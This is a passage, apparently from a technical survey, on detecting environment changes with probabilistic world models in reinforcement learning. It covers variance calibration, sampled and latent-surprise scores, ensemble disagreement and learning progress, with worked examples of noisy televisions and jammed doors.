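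Jordahn and colleagues found that plain NLL training gave an average test NLL of 212 for one molecular energy in the QM9 dataset, which implies an average z² in the hundreds. When they multiplied all the predicted variances by a single factor, fitted on data held out from training, the NLL fell to −2.28. For predicting ages from photographs, it fell from 27.4 to 3.37. Most of the networks had learned which cases were noisier and got only the overall scale wrong. For Californian house prices, rescaling lowered the NLL only from 0.68 to 0.55, probably because training had stopped before the network memorised the data.

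A detector that uses a collapsed variance raises false alarms almost constantly, even though the model looks excellent on its training data. Predicted variance can also collapse where there are no training data. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) reports this for a small network with the usual mean and variance outputs, but another way of parameterising the Gaussian kept the variance roughly constant. An agent whose variance collapsed in this way would raise an alarm on entering an unfamiliar room.

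### Choosing a training method

**β-NLL.** Seitzer and colleagues proposed multiplying the loss for each point by a power of its predicted variance:

L_β = ⌊s^(2β)⌋ × [½ ln s² + (x − m)² / (2s²)].

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean that training treats the factor as a constant, so it changes how much each point counts without rewarding the network for changing the variance. The gradients become

∂L_β/∂m = (m − x) / s^(2−2β)

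∂L_β/∂s² = (s² − (x − m)²) / (2s^(4−2β)).

When β is 0, L_β is the ordinary NLL, and when β is 1, the mean learns exactly as it would from squared error. Seitzer and colleagues recommend starting with β at 0.5, which shrinks the 800-fold imbalance on the sine curve to about 28-fold. The best variance is still the average squared error. The value of L_β does not measure how good the model is, so a designer should monitor the ordinary NLL.

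In a simulated task where a robot arm picks up and places an object, a β of 0.5 cut the prediction error from 0.00163 to 0.00096, slightly below the 0.00103 from squared-error training. The average log-likelihood (minus the NLL) rose from 18.7 to 24.7, and its standard deviation across five runs fell from 7.3 to 0.08. In the simpler sliding task, the error fell by two thirds. But in estimating depth from photographs, the error fell by less than 2% and the log-likelihood worsened from −4.5 to −7.5. β-NLL also does not prevent collapse. In tests by Jordahn and colleagues, its NLL on the molecular energy was 81 before rescaling.

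**Training the mean first and regularising the two outputs separately.** Nix and Weigend had already recommended a warm-up period that holds the variance fixed while the mean learns. Sluijterman and colleagues found that this fixed the fit to the sine curve, and so did penalising the variance more strongly than the mean, even without a warm-up. A warm-up reduced the error from 8.87 to 1.00 on the Yacht benchmark, and separate penalties reduced it from 2.20 to 0.47 on the Energy benchmark. Some datasets showed no clear benefit, but separate penalties never did significantly worse than equal ones. Because the noise level usually varies more smoothly than the mean, Sluijterman and colleagues suggest regularising the variance about ten times as strongly when there is no time to search for the best values.

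Wong-Toi and colleagues shorten the search by trying only combinations where ρ = 1 − γ, a diagonal line that should cross the balanced region according to their theory. The resulting models' predicted standard deviations matched actual errors better than β-NLL's on five of six datasets. Their predicted means were more accurate on three datasets, equally accurate on one and less accurate on two.

**Fitting the variance on held-out data.** Jordahn and colleagues trained a network to predict only the mean, froze it and then fitted the variance on held-out data. They predicted the variance with a separate linear function of the activations at each of several layers, and averaged the resulting distributions. The choice of layers matters because a network that predicts only means may discard whatever determines the noise. If a television has the same average brightness on every channel but flickers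 more on some, a network can predict the mean without representing the channel. Activations from intermediate layers usually worked better than those from the last layer.

The table gives their average test NLLs (lower is better). They rescaled the variances from plain NLL and β-NLL using the same held-out data, because collapse would otherwise have dominated the comparison.

| Prediction task | One constant variance | Plain NLL | β-NLL | Variance fitted on held-out data |
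|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular orbital energy | −2.00 | −2.28 | −2.27 | −2.30 |
| Molecular internal energy | −2.85 | −2.93 | −2.86 | −3.46 |
| Age from a photograph | 3.43 | 3.37 | 3.32 | 3.25 |
| Californian house prices | 0.663 | 0.546 | 0.434 | 0.519 |

On another molecular energy, 200 held-out points were enough for this method to beat the rescaled alternatives. It can also add variance predictions to a large model that would take too much compute to retrain.

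**One constant variance.** A designer can also train the mean on squared error and set a single variance for each reading from held-out errors. Setting the variance this way doesn't affect the mean and cannot produce spiky variances. It suits the door, whose scatter is always the same, but fails for a television that the agent can switch on and off. Suppose the screen is on half the time, with a standard deviation of 10 when on and 0.1 when off. The constant variance is then about 50, so z² averages 2 when the screen is on and almost 0 when it is off. A shift of 5 units while the screen is off would be 50 true standard deviations, but z would be only about 0.7.

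These methods can be combined because they fix different problems. A warm-up, β-NLL or squared-error training helps keep the predicted mean accurate, and held-out data correct the scale of the variance. A change detector needs both, so a reasonable default is to fit the mean well first and then fit or rescale the variance on separate data. If the noise is constant, the simplest option is enough.

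### Checking the variance on clean held-out data

The checks need data from the unchanged environment that played no part in training, in deciding when to stop or in rescaling the variance.

A designer should check the mean first, because z² can't reveal a region that the model has wrongly labelled as noisy. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (2022) proposes that a model with a variance output should have a mean squared error no worse than that of a comparable model trained only to predict the mean. If its error is worse, the detector will miss changes wherever the model has predicted a higher variance to account for the extra error. Comparing the two models' errors region by region shows where the extra error is. The average of z should also be close to 0, since a biased mean can hide a change.

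The next check is whether z² averages about 1 over all the data. An average well above 1 means false alarms, and one well below 1 means the detector will be slow or miss changes. An average of 1 isn't enough, though, because predicted variances that are too large in some places can offset ones that are too small in others, as with the television above.

Pernot (2023), in *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification*, checks the uncertainties of a model that predicted energies for 13,885 molecules. The average z², the squared error divided by the predicted variance, was 0.96. He sorted the molecules by predicted uncertainty into 100 bins and computed a 95% confidence interval for the average z² in each bin. If the predicted variances were correct, about 95% of the intervals should contain 1, and 86% did. When he sorted by molecular mass instead, only 60% did. Many bins of light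 molecules had averages around 0.5, which means their predicted standard deviations were about 1.4 times too large. This problem was mostly hidden when he sorted by predicted uncertainty, which is the more common check.

For an agent, the natural bins are regions of the state space, types of action and time within the episode. Random groups seldom uncover a local fault. If z² is too high in one room, the detector will raise an alarm whenever the agent goes there, as if the room had changed. A model that infers hidden conditions during an episode may predict poorly in the first steps, and if the predicted variance does not reflect this, the detector will raise false alarms at the start of every episode. When the input is an image, Pernot suggests grouping by the model's internal variables or by the predicted value.

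Pernot recommends at least 100 points per bin and bootstrapped confidence intervals, which come from repeatedly redrawing the data at random and recomputing the average. Successive steps in an episode are not independent, so the designer should redraw whole episodes. Rare extreme errors make even these intervals unreliable. *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* (2024) compared the average z² with another calibration statistic on 33 datasets, and the two agreed on only 14. One dataset passed the z² check despite a huge average because its confidence interval was very wide.

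The last check is interval coverage, which is how often outcomes fall inside the model's predicted range. If errors are normally distributed, 95% of outcomes should lie within 1.96 predicted standard deviations of the predicted mean. Coverage can be wrong even when z² averages 1. Suppose z has a standard deviation of 0.8 on 98% of steps and 4.3 on the rest, perhaps when the agent bumps into something. The average of z² is still about 1, and the 95% interval covers about 97% of outcomes, so the model looks slightly cautious. But about 1% of steps fall beyond three standard deviations, compared with the 0.27% expected under a normal distribution. A detector with its threshold at three standard deviations would therefore raise almost four times as many false alarms as expected. The designer needs to check coverage at the threshold the detector will use.

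Jordahn and colleagues found the same pattern in real models, averaged over 13 prediction tasks:

| Method | Outside an interval meant to miss 20% | Outside an interval meant to miss 1% |
|---|---|---|
| One constant variance | 14.2% | 7.5% |
| Plain NLL, rescaled | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| β-NLL, rescaled | 11.5% | 2.0% |
| Variance fitted on held-out data | 11.4% | 1.2% |
| Locally adaptive conformal prediction | 20.5% | 1.1% |

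Conformal prediction sets its limits from ranked errors on held-out data instead of assuming a normal distribution. The locally adaptive version divides each error by its predicted standard deviation before ranking, so a detector can use it to set a threshold directly on the size of z. It guarantees coverage only on average, so the threshold can still be too strict in one room and too lax in another.

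One rescaling is enough if z² is off by a similar factor everywhere. Otherwise, the designer can correct each bin separately, as *Can bin-wise scaling improve consistency and adaptivity of prediction uncertainty* (2023) examines. If z² averages 4 in a bin, errors there are twice as large as predicted, so the designer doubles the predicted standard deviation. Finer corrections need more data. When Jordahn and colleagues replaced the single factor with a flexible curve on the photographs, the NLL for β-NLL rose from 3.32 to 6.57. Rescaling can't fix a bad mean. On the neglected part of the sine curve, z² already averages 1, so the correction factor would be 1 and the detector would keep missing changes there until the mean improved.

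## Scoring images, latent states and outcomes with several possibilities

A well-calibrated mean and variance can still describe an environment badly if the outcomes do not cluster around a single value. Suppose the room also has a swing door. Half of all pushes open it 1.0 m to the left and half 1.0 m to the right, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m on each side. If left counts as positive, the mean is 0 and the variance is 1² + 0.1² = 1.01. A perfectly trained Gaussian model therefore centers its prediction on a closed door, which never follows a push. Each ordinary push lands about one predicted standard deviation from the mean, so z² averages 1 and the model passes the basic calibration check.

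If the door then jams shut, z is 0 at every push, the best possible score, and the average NLL falls from 1.42 nats to 0.92. A two-sided test would detect after several pushes that the scores are too low. The test would miss a door that comes loose and swings to positions drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.01, because the averages of z and z² stay the same.

One remedy is to keep the NLL but let the network output several weighted Gaussians. With one Gaussian on each side of the swing door, an ordinary push has an average NLL of −0.19 nats and a jam has about 48.6. The agent still has to subtract the entropy. Mixtures have no simple entropy formula, but the agent can estimate the entropy by sampling from the model. Mixtures are hard to extend to images. Averaging a picture of the door to the left with one of the door to the right gives two half-transparent doors,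 and a mixture over 10,000 pixels would have to cover every combination of things that can vary. Many detectors therefore use samples or compressed codes.

### The average distance to sampled predictions

Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, use recurrent networks that learn the distribution of each reading from past observations and can draw samples from it. They train five models, draw eight samples from each and score a step by the average distance between the 40 samples and the actual observation x:

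A = (1/40) × (|x − x̂₁| + … + |x − x̂₄₀|),

where |x − x̂| is the sum of the absolute differences over all readings.

The networks learn how widely outcomes scatter, but the score does not divide by that scatter. For a normally distributed reading and a perfect model, the average distance is 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ. The television's average stays at 11.3, with fluctuations of about 4 from step to step. When somebody screws the stop into the floor, the first door's average distance rises only from 0.11 to 0.21. The agent would need about 7,500 pushes to reduce the noise in the total to half of that rise. That is far fewer than the 50 million needed with squared errors, but the normalised score needed only one push.

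The average distance between pairs of samples estimates how large the score should be under pure noise. Dividing each reading's score by this estimate gives a normalised score that averages 1 under pure noise. Danesh and Fern tried some other scores and found none significantly better than the plain average. Their environments may explain this, since Chobanov (2023) points out in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that earlier work of this kind assumed noise-free environments with deterministic transitions, where normalising has little noise to remove.

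The average distance to the samples also fails on the swing door. After an ordinary push, half the samples are close to the door and half are about 2 m away, so the score is about 1.06. A jammed door is 1 m from all of them and scores 1.00, so it looks slightly more normal than a working one.

The networks can also predict 10 or 20 steps ahead by feeding their samples back in as inputs. Danesh and Fern found that longer horizons helped with slowly drifting sensors, but performance averaged over all the changes they tested was similar at 1, 10 and 20 steps. In an environment where noise accumulates, the samples would spread out as the horizon grew, and the noise floor would rise.

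### The distance to the nearest sample

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) introduced PEDM, a detector that later work often uses for comparison. PEDM trains an ensemble of networks, each of which predicts a probability distribution over the next state from the current state and action. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes PEDM's score as a "sampled prediction error". *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024), a study limited to deterministic environments, writes the score as the plain Euclidean distance between the predicted and the observed next state. That formula omits the predicted variance, so under lasting noise the score would have a floor proportional to the noise.

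When outcomes are random, it matters how a detector combines its samples. Scoring an observation by its distance to the nearest sample works even when several outcomes are possible. With 40 samples, an ordinary push of the swing door lands about 1 cm from the nearest sample, while a jammed door is about 78 cm from the nearest sample.

This score works well for a few readings but poorly for many. If the predicted density at an observation is p, a ball of radius r around it contains about N × p × V × r^d of the N samples, where d is the number of readings and V is the volume of a ball of radius 1. The nearest sample lies roughly at the radius where this count reaches 1. Since p is proportional to 1/σ^d, the distance to the nearest sample is typically of order σN^(−1/d).

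With 40 samples, N^(−1/d) is 0.025 for one reading, 0.69 for ten and 0.88 for 28. The simulated robot Ant in Danesh and Fern's tests has 28 readings. For an image of 10,000 pixels, the value is almost exactly 1, so extra samples hardly help. Halving the floor takes 2^d times as many samples, or about 270 million times as many for Ant.

| Average score per push | Swing door as before | Door jams shut | Door opens only to the left |
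|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian z² | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average distance to 40 samples | 1.06 m | 1.00 m | 1.06 m |
| Distance to the nearest of 40 samples | about 0.01 m | about 0.78 m | about 0.01 m |
| NLL under two Gaussians | −0.19 nats | 48.6 nats | −0.19 nats |

None of these scores changes when the door starts opening only to the left, because each push still has an ordinary outcome. The change shows only over a series of pushes. The average of z goes from 0 to about 1, and ten left openings in a row had a probability of 1 in 1,024 under the old rule. Even the average of z would not detect a change to strict alternation between left and right. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, tested a similar change by replacing noise that was independent from step to step with noise correlated over time. They found that leading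 detectors could not identify it, and argue that one-step prediction errors are unlikely to reveal changes that barely affect each transition.

### Conformal limits on reconstruction error

Prashant and colleagues train five conditional variational autoencoders. Given the current state, each one compresses the next state into a short code and tries to reconstruct it from that code, and the score is the reconstruction error. Because the code depends on the actual outcome, it can record whether the door went left or right, so neither outcome needs to produce a large error. But a short code can't record thousands of independent random pixels, so static would still leave a noise floor.

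The conformal part only sets the limit, which is the value below which a fraction δ of the five networks' pooled errors in the training environment fall. The detector raises an alarm if all five errors for a new transition exceed this limit. Prashant and colleagues state that this guarantees a detection rate of 1 − δ. Since the calibration data contain no changes, the guarantee holds only if a change produces errors at least as large as ordinary ones. A television that freezes on an easily reconstructed picture would break that assumption.

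A high guaranteed detection rate also brings a high false alarm rate, as Prashant and colleagues acknowledge. With δ at 0.05, 95% of ordinary errors are above the limit. Requiring all five networks to agree lowers the false alarm rate to 77% if their errors are independent, and by less if they are correlated. An agent that needs few false alarms should instead set the limit near the top of the ordinary errors, although this does not guarantee any detection rate.

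Their main results use the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which does not depend on the limit. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen changed case scores higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It was between 0.73 and 0.81 for altered physics and disturbed actions in four simulated tasks. A separate test counted alarms in rarely visited, highly random states as correct. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) adds that the method is sensitive to errors in the learned model and to the quality of its reconstructions.

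Neither these autoencoders nor Danesh and Fern's networks take the agent's action as an input, so they learn what usually follows a state under one fixed way of behaving. If the agent later behaves differently, the score can rise even though the environment has not changed.

### The noise floor of latent surprise

World models of the Dreamer type do most of their predicting in a latent space, which consists of compressed codes instead of pixels. At each step, the model predicts a distribution p over the code from its history alone. When the new image arrives, it infers a second distribution, q, from the history and the image. Its surprise is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far q is from p:

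KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(z) ln [q(z) / p(z)],

where the sum runs over all possible codes z (here z is a code, not the normalised error).

This signal handles several possible outcomes well, because p can give half its probability to "left" and half to "right". It still has a noise floor. Suppose the television shows one of 32 pictures, chosen at random at each step, and each picture has its own code. The best possible p gives each code a probability of 1/32, while q gives all its probability to the code for the picture shown, so the surprise is ln 32, or about 3.47 nats, at every step.

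If the model is right, the expected KL is the entropy of p minus the average entropy of q. The agent can compute both entropies, H(p) and H(q), and subtract the difference:

KL(q ‖ p) − [H(p) − H(q)] = −Σ q(z) ln p(z) − H(p).

The right-hand side is the average NLL of the inferred code minus the entropy of the prediction, the same correction that section 2 applied to normal readings. Suppose a door sticks on one push in ten and then, after a change, sticks every time:

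| Average, in nats | Television | Door before | Door after |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 3.47 | 0.33 | 2.30 |
| Expected KL | 3.47 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | 1.98 |

As with the raw NLL, the unchanged television scores higher than the changed door. The subtraction corrects the average but not the fluctuations, so the agent should also divide by their standard deviation, which it can compute from p.

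The floor can be much higher than 3.47 nats. DreamerV2 describes each image with 32 variables of 32 classes each, so the KL would be about 111 nats per step if an image made all of them unpredictable. Training discourages this because the loss adds the KL to the reconstruction error, so storing a detail helps only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it increases the KL. Identifying one of 32 pictures easily justifies an extra 3.47 nats of KL, but storing random pixels probably doesn't justify the increase. If the code leaves out the static, the noise floor disappears, but the KL can no longer show that the static has changed.

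DreamerV3's loss adds its own floor by replacing the KL with 1 nat whenever the KL is smaller than that. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) reproduces this loss. Below 1 nat, training doesn't directly push the surprise any lower, so even a perfectly predictable room can leave up to about 1 nat of surprise.

### A bound that needs no threshold

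Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, propose comparing the surprise with another quantity from the same model, so that nobody has to choose a threshold. Let h be the model's history, x the new image and h₀ an empty history. They treat a step as normal if

KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h)] ≤ KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀)] − KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀,x)].

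The left side is the usual surprise. The right side measures how much the image helps the model infer the code when it has no history. Moving the last term to the left gives a simpler condition, that the loss from removing the image plus the loss from removing the history should not exceed the loss from removing both. After a change, the model predicts the wrong code from its history, so the surprise grows and can exceed the right side.

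The inequality can cancel noise under favourable conditions. The history doesn't help predict which of the television's 32 pictures comes next, so p(z|h) and p(z|h₀) both give each code a probability of 1/32. If the image alone identifies the code, the television adds 3.47 nats to each side, which doesn't affect the comparison. But if the image alone gives the right code a probability of only 0.8, the right side falls by 0.22 nats, and in a room with nothing but the television the detector would raise an alarm at every step. Predictable objects in the scene usually add more to the right side than to the left. This margin helps prevent such false alarms, but it can also hide a small change.

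Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues derive a guarantee only for a model whose surprise has fallen to zero, a condition that excludes environments with a noisy TV. They also warn that KL divergence is not a true distance, so the bound can fail for reasons other than a change.

They trained DreamerV2 agents in normal environments and then introduced changes such as a door that no longer opens, invisible cars or longer limbs. Their main baseline was Danesh and Fern's RIQN detector, with settings tuned for each environment.

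| Test environments | Number of changes | False positive rate, bound | False positive rate, RIQN | AUC, latent surprise | AUC, RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | 5 | at most 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.73–0.99 | 0.60–0.95 |
| Atari | 12 | at most 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.71–0.99 | 0.27–0.99 |
| DeepMind Control | 24 | at most 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.51–0.99 | 0.43–0.99 |

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues computed the AUC from the left side of the inequality alone, so the false positive rates and detection delays test the bound itself but the AUC does not. On Atari, the bound raised an alarm sooner than RIQN for all 12 changes. On DeepMind Control, a set of simulated robots, RIQN was faster for half of the changes, though with many more false alarms. The bound was slow to detect subtle changes, taking about 53 steps when a boxer lost the use of one arm. For a four-legged robot with stiffer joints, another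 subtle change, the AUC was about 0.51, no better than guessing.

RIQN was a weak baseline in these tests. Danesh and Fern designed it for inputs of 4 to 28 readings, but these tests used images. A detector that compared images decoded from p and q did better than RIQN in most Atari tests but needed a tuned threshold. In one MiniGrid test, where lava appeared around the goal, no threshold on reconstruction error seemed to separate normal steps from changed ones.

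The experiments don't show how well the bound works under lasting noise. Random noise was added only as a change to detect, in the images of the simulated robots partway through an episode. None of the environments had an added source of static from the beginning, so the low false positive rates are little evidence of how the bound would handle a noisy TV. When the added noise was weak, RIQN had a higher AUC than the latent surprise on all four robots, perhaps because the encoder filters out small fluctuations.

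The bound can also mistake unfamiliar parts of an unchanged environment for a change. In one test, agents had always crossed a room from left to right and had hardly ever seen the back of its door. When they started on the other side, the detector flagged the back of the door as a change. The detector's accuracy in that environment was 0.49, but rose to 0.91 when the agents had trained from both sides.

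### Rejecting surprising input

*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* uses the same surprise signal for the opposite purpose, treating surprising input as corrupted and keeping it out of the agent's decisions. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues first found that DreamerV3's surprise grew with noise intensity in every environment they tested in their driving and robot simulators, although the environments' rules stayed the same. Raw surprise therefore can't be used to distinguish a failing camera from a change in the environment.

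For an agent with several sensors, the method uses the combination of inputs with the lowest KL and ignores the rest. During training, the researchers randomly removed inputs so that a missing sensor would not itself look surprising. In the driving simulator CARLA, they corrupted up to five sensors with noise, glare, jitter or delay, always leaving at least one intact. The agent kept earning high rewards as sensors failed, while an ordinary DreamerV3 agent's rewards fell steeply.

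For an agent with a single camera, the method reconstructs each image without using the history and rejects the image if the reconstruction error is more than five standard deviations from its average in the normal environment. The agent has no other input, so it then acts on its own predictions until an image passes the test. In a four-lane driving task, this method gave the highest scores for every type of corruption. When Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues applied a similar filter to the video-generation model Cosmos, the average quality score for corrupted input rose from 0.755 to 0.810.

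All of these tests corrupted the sensors without changing the environment's rules. If the rules did change, the version for several sensors would favour the inputs that still agree with the old rules and discard the evidence of the change. For example, if a camera shows the door jammed while a map shows it open as usual, this version would favour the map, which has the lowest KL. The single-camera version is less likely to reject an image of the jammed door, because it ignores the history and checks only whether the image resembles those from the normal environment. An image of a closed door does, so the test would accept it but fail to detect the jam.

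An agent that faces both sensor faults and real changes could compare its sensors before rejecting a reading. Dirt on a lens affects one camera, while a jammed door should cause large prediction errors in every sensor that can detect it.

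## Separating noise from the model's own ignorance

Suppose the agent leaves the television room and enters a workshop it has never visited. The model predicts that the workshop door will open 1.0 m when pushed, but it opens only 0.8 m. In the old room, an error of this size was a sign that somebody had screwed a stop into the floor. Here nothing has changed, and the model is wrong only because it has no data on this door.

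The predicted variance does not solve this problem, because the model has no past errors in the workshop to learn from. If it predicts the scatter it learned from other doors, 0.1 m, then z is −2, the same as for the door with the stop. The agent therefore also needs to know how far off the predicted mean might be.

### How an ensemble splits its variance

The usual way to estimate this is to train several models, called an ensemble, on the same task. The models start from different random weights and often train on different random samples of the data. They learn similar means where data are plentiful and different ones where data are scarce.

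For a single reading, model i predicts a mean mᵢ and a variance sᵢ². To combine the models, imagine picking one at random and drawing an outcome from its distribution. The average outcome is m̄, the average of the predicted means. Outcomes from model i have an average square of sᵢ² + mᵢ². A variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so the total variance is

avg(sᵢ²) + [avg(mᵢ²) − m̄²] = v + D,

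where v is the average predicted variance and D is the variance of the predicted means. In the standard interpretation, which *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) repeats, v measures aleatoric uncertainty and D measures epistemic uncertainty. D is the ensemble disagreement.

Suppose five models predict that the workshop door will open 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 m, each with a noise variance of 0.01. The mean is 1.0 m, and the squared distances from it are 0.16, 0.04, 0, 0.04 and 0.16, which average 0.08. Adding the noise variance gives a total variance of 0.09. If the door opens 0.8 m, the squared error is 0.04, which gives a score of 4 when divided by the noise variance alone and 0.44 when divided by the total.

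With only five models, D is a rough estimate. If the predictions were independent draws from a normal distribution, D would typically be off by about 60%.

### Which variance to divide by

The table gives average scores for a familiar door and for unfamiliar doors like the one in the workshop. It assumes that an unfamiliar door's true average is equally likely to be any of the five predictions. The stop reduces the average opening by 0.2 m.

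| | v | D | Average e²/v | Average e²/(v + D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar door, unchanged | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Familiar door with a stop | 0.01 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Unfamiliar door, unchanged | 0.01 | 0.08 | 9 | 1 |
| Unfamiliar door with a stop | 0.01 | 0.08 | 13 | 1.44 |

Dividing by the noise alone makes an unchanged door in a new room score higher than a changed door in the old one, so an exploring agent would raise false alarms wherever it went. Dividing by the total removes these false alarms but makes changes in unfamiliar places hard to detect. The stop raises the average score of an unfamiliar door by only 0.44, while scores vary by about 1 between unfamiliar doors.

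Dividing by the total also fails if the agent adds up scores from several pushes as though they were independent. Noise differs from push to push, but the model's bias stays the same until it retrains. The average of n pushes has variance D + v/n around the ensemble's prediction, but a detector that assumes independence would use (D + v)/n. For ten pushes, these are 0.081 and 0.009. If the workshop door has always opened 0.8 m on average, the average of the ten pushes is about 0.2 m from the prediction. That is less than one standard deviation by the correct formula, but more than two if the detector assumes independence.

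Under a better rule, the agent compares D with v before each action. If D is more than, say, a quarter of v, the agent treats the situation as unfamiliar, collects data and does not count the outcome as evidence of change. Otherwise it adds e²/(v + D) to its evidence. Dividing by v instead would make little difference, because v + D is then at most 25% larger than v. For an unchanged door, e²/v is at most 1.25 on average, and the stop still raises the average of e²/(v + D) to at least 4.2. In the workshop D is eight times v, so the agent would collect data on the door before judging whether it had changed.

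The limit should apply to the ratio D/v, not to D itself. If each model learned a mean by averaging its own n readings, D would be about v/n. After 1,000 frames of the television, D would be 0.1, ten times its value for a door that each model had seen open only once. The ratio would be about 1/n in both cases, which is 0.001 for the television and 1 for the door, so a limit of a quarter corresponds to about four observations. When readings are nearly deterministic, v needs a minimum value, as s does in the normalised error.

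Because the agent computes D for the state it is leaving, the rule still works when a change sends it somewhere new. If pushing a familiar door suddenly leads to a room the agent has never seen, that outcome counts as evidence of a change. In an unfamiliar state, an outcome far outside even the total variance is worth recording, but it could also mean that the ensemble was overconfident, since the agent has no earlier outcomes there to compare it with.

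Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021), in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection*, also use both quantities. Their detector merges an ensemble's predictions into one normal distribution with the total variance and scores each outcome under it. Each time the agent meets a new version of the environment, the detector waits through a warm-up period whose length depends on the ensemble's disagreement. They argue that some warm-up is unavoidable because no method can cope with an environment that may change arbitrarily fast. However, the warm-up covers a period of time, while the rule above applies to each state and action, so a robot that first enters a workshop long after the warm-up has only the total variance to protect it from false alarms.

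### Why disagreement alone does not detect change

Ensemble disagreement, D, is low for static once the models have learned its average. But D is calculated from the state, the action and the models' weights, without using the outcome. Suppose all five models have learned that the old door opens 1.0 m. When the stop reduces this to 0.8 m, they all still predict 1.0 m, and D stays at zero however often the agent pushes the door. D can rise only if the models retrain and adjust at different speeds.

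A change can raise D earlier if it takes the agent into unfamiliar states. If gravity doubles and a robot falls over, it will soon be in postures it has never been in, and the models may disagree about what happens next. The same would happen if the robot tripped under normal gravity, so we can't tell from the disagreement which of the two occurred.

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, derive a decomposition that includes what the ensemble leaves out. With squared error as the loss, it becomes

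(m̄ − μ)² + D + v,

where μ is the true average outcome. The models can supply D and v by themselves, but the bias term on the left requires knowledge of the real environment. For the familiar door, the three terms are 0, 0 and 0.01 before the stop, and 0.04, 0 and 0.01 after it. The change appears entirely in the bias, which the agent can estimate only by comparing predictions with outcomes.

### Learning progress as a test of reducibility

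Learning progress, which Schmidhuber proposed as a reward for curious agents, also tests whether an error is reducible. Hou and colleagues built an exploration method on it, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), which uses two networks. A dynamics model predicts the next observation. After each step, the agent computes ε, the logarithm of the mean squared error over all pixels, and stores it in a short queue with the observation and action. At regular intervals, the dynamics model trains on past transitions, and an error model trains on the queue, which still holds the errors of the previous dynamics model. The error model therefore learns how large an error that previous version would make on average. The reward is

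r = (expected ε of the previous version) − (ε of the current version).

Because ε is a logarithm, halving the mean squared error gives a reward of 0.69 whatever the units. On static, r averages zero but still fluctuates because ε varies from step to step. It varies by about 2.2 for a single normally distributed reading, but only about 0.05 for 784 independent pixels. The method therefore gives a much steadier signal for images than for a single door.

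Hou and colleagues show that the difference between the old model's error and the new model's can be negative even when the model has gained information, and that using an expected error avoids the problem. They also prove that, for n readings, the reward is at least 2/n times the information gain, which measures how far the data shifted the model's beliefs about its parameters. They call the reward a monotone indicator of information gain, but a lower bound doesn't guarantee that a larger reward means a larger gain. Their analysis assumes normally distributed noise with the same variance everywhere, so it doesn't cover a television that the agent can switch on and off.

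One test of LPM used a simulated maze of three rooms with 2,176 states to visit. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from remembered states did best, reaching 1,276 states. LPM led when one wall showed random pixels (1,434 states) and when the idle action replaced the view with a random photograph (1,340). In the task with a car in a valley, ensemble disagreement covered 91% of the states without noise, and LPM covered 77%. When the agent could trigger random observations, disagreement fell to 61% and LPM to 67%. With five runs per method and a standard deviation of almost 15 points for LPM, that lead is weak evidence that LPM explores more under noise, but its coverage clearly fell less. LPM also needs only two networks.

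None of these environments changed its rules, but the formula shows what would happen if one did. Right after somebody fits the stop, the error model still expects the old errors, so r for the door drops to about −2.3 on average, and it turns positive only when the dynamics model relearns. The early drop compares an error with its expected size, as the normalised error does, and a first visit to an unfamiliar room could cause a similar drop. The later rise shows that the error was reducible. Disagreement and learning progress therefore complement each other:

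| Cause of large errors | Disagreement when the errors begin | Error after training on the new data |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Low | Stays the same |
| Ignorance | High | Falls |
| Shift in the average outcome | Low | Falls |

Learning progress can be zero even when an error is reducible. The network that fitted only part of the sine curve made almost no progress on the rest, although a better training method would have removed the error. An agent that uses learning progress to identify noise would misclassify the rest of the curve as noise.

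### The dispute over entropy-based measures

For categorical outcomes, such as whether a door opens or sticks, researchers usually split entropy instead of variance. The entropy of the ensemble's average prediction equals the average entropy of the individual predictions, which represents noise, plus the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of model, which represents ignorance.

The identity is correct, but Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that its terms do not measure what their names suggest. If nobody has ever pushed a door, and an agent considers every probability of it sticking from 0 to 1 equally plausible, the total uncertainty is 1 bit. The split attributes 0.72 bits to noise and 0.28 bits, the mutual information, to ignorance, although the agent is as ignorant as it could be. Mutual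 information reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the agent knows that the door either always sticks or never does, but not which. That agent knows much more, since a single push would tell it the answer. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than lack of knowledge.

They also object to adding noise and ignorance to get total uncertainty. A learner without data should have maximum total uncertainty and maximum ignorance. If those maximums are equal, the noise estimate must be zero, even if the outcome is random. On this view, subtracting ignorance from total uncertainty gives at best a lower limit on the noise.

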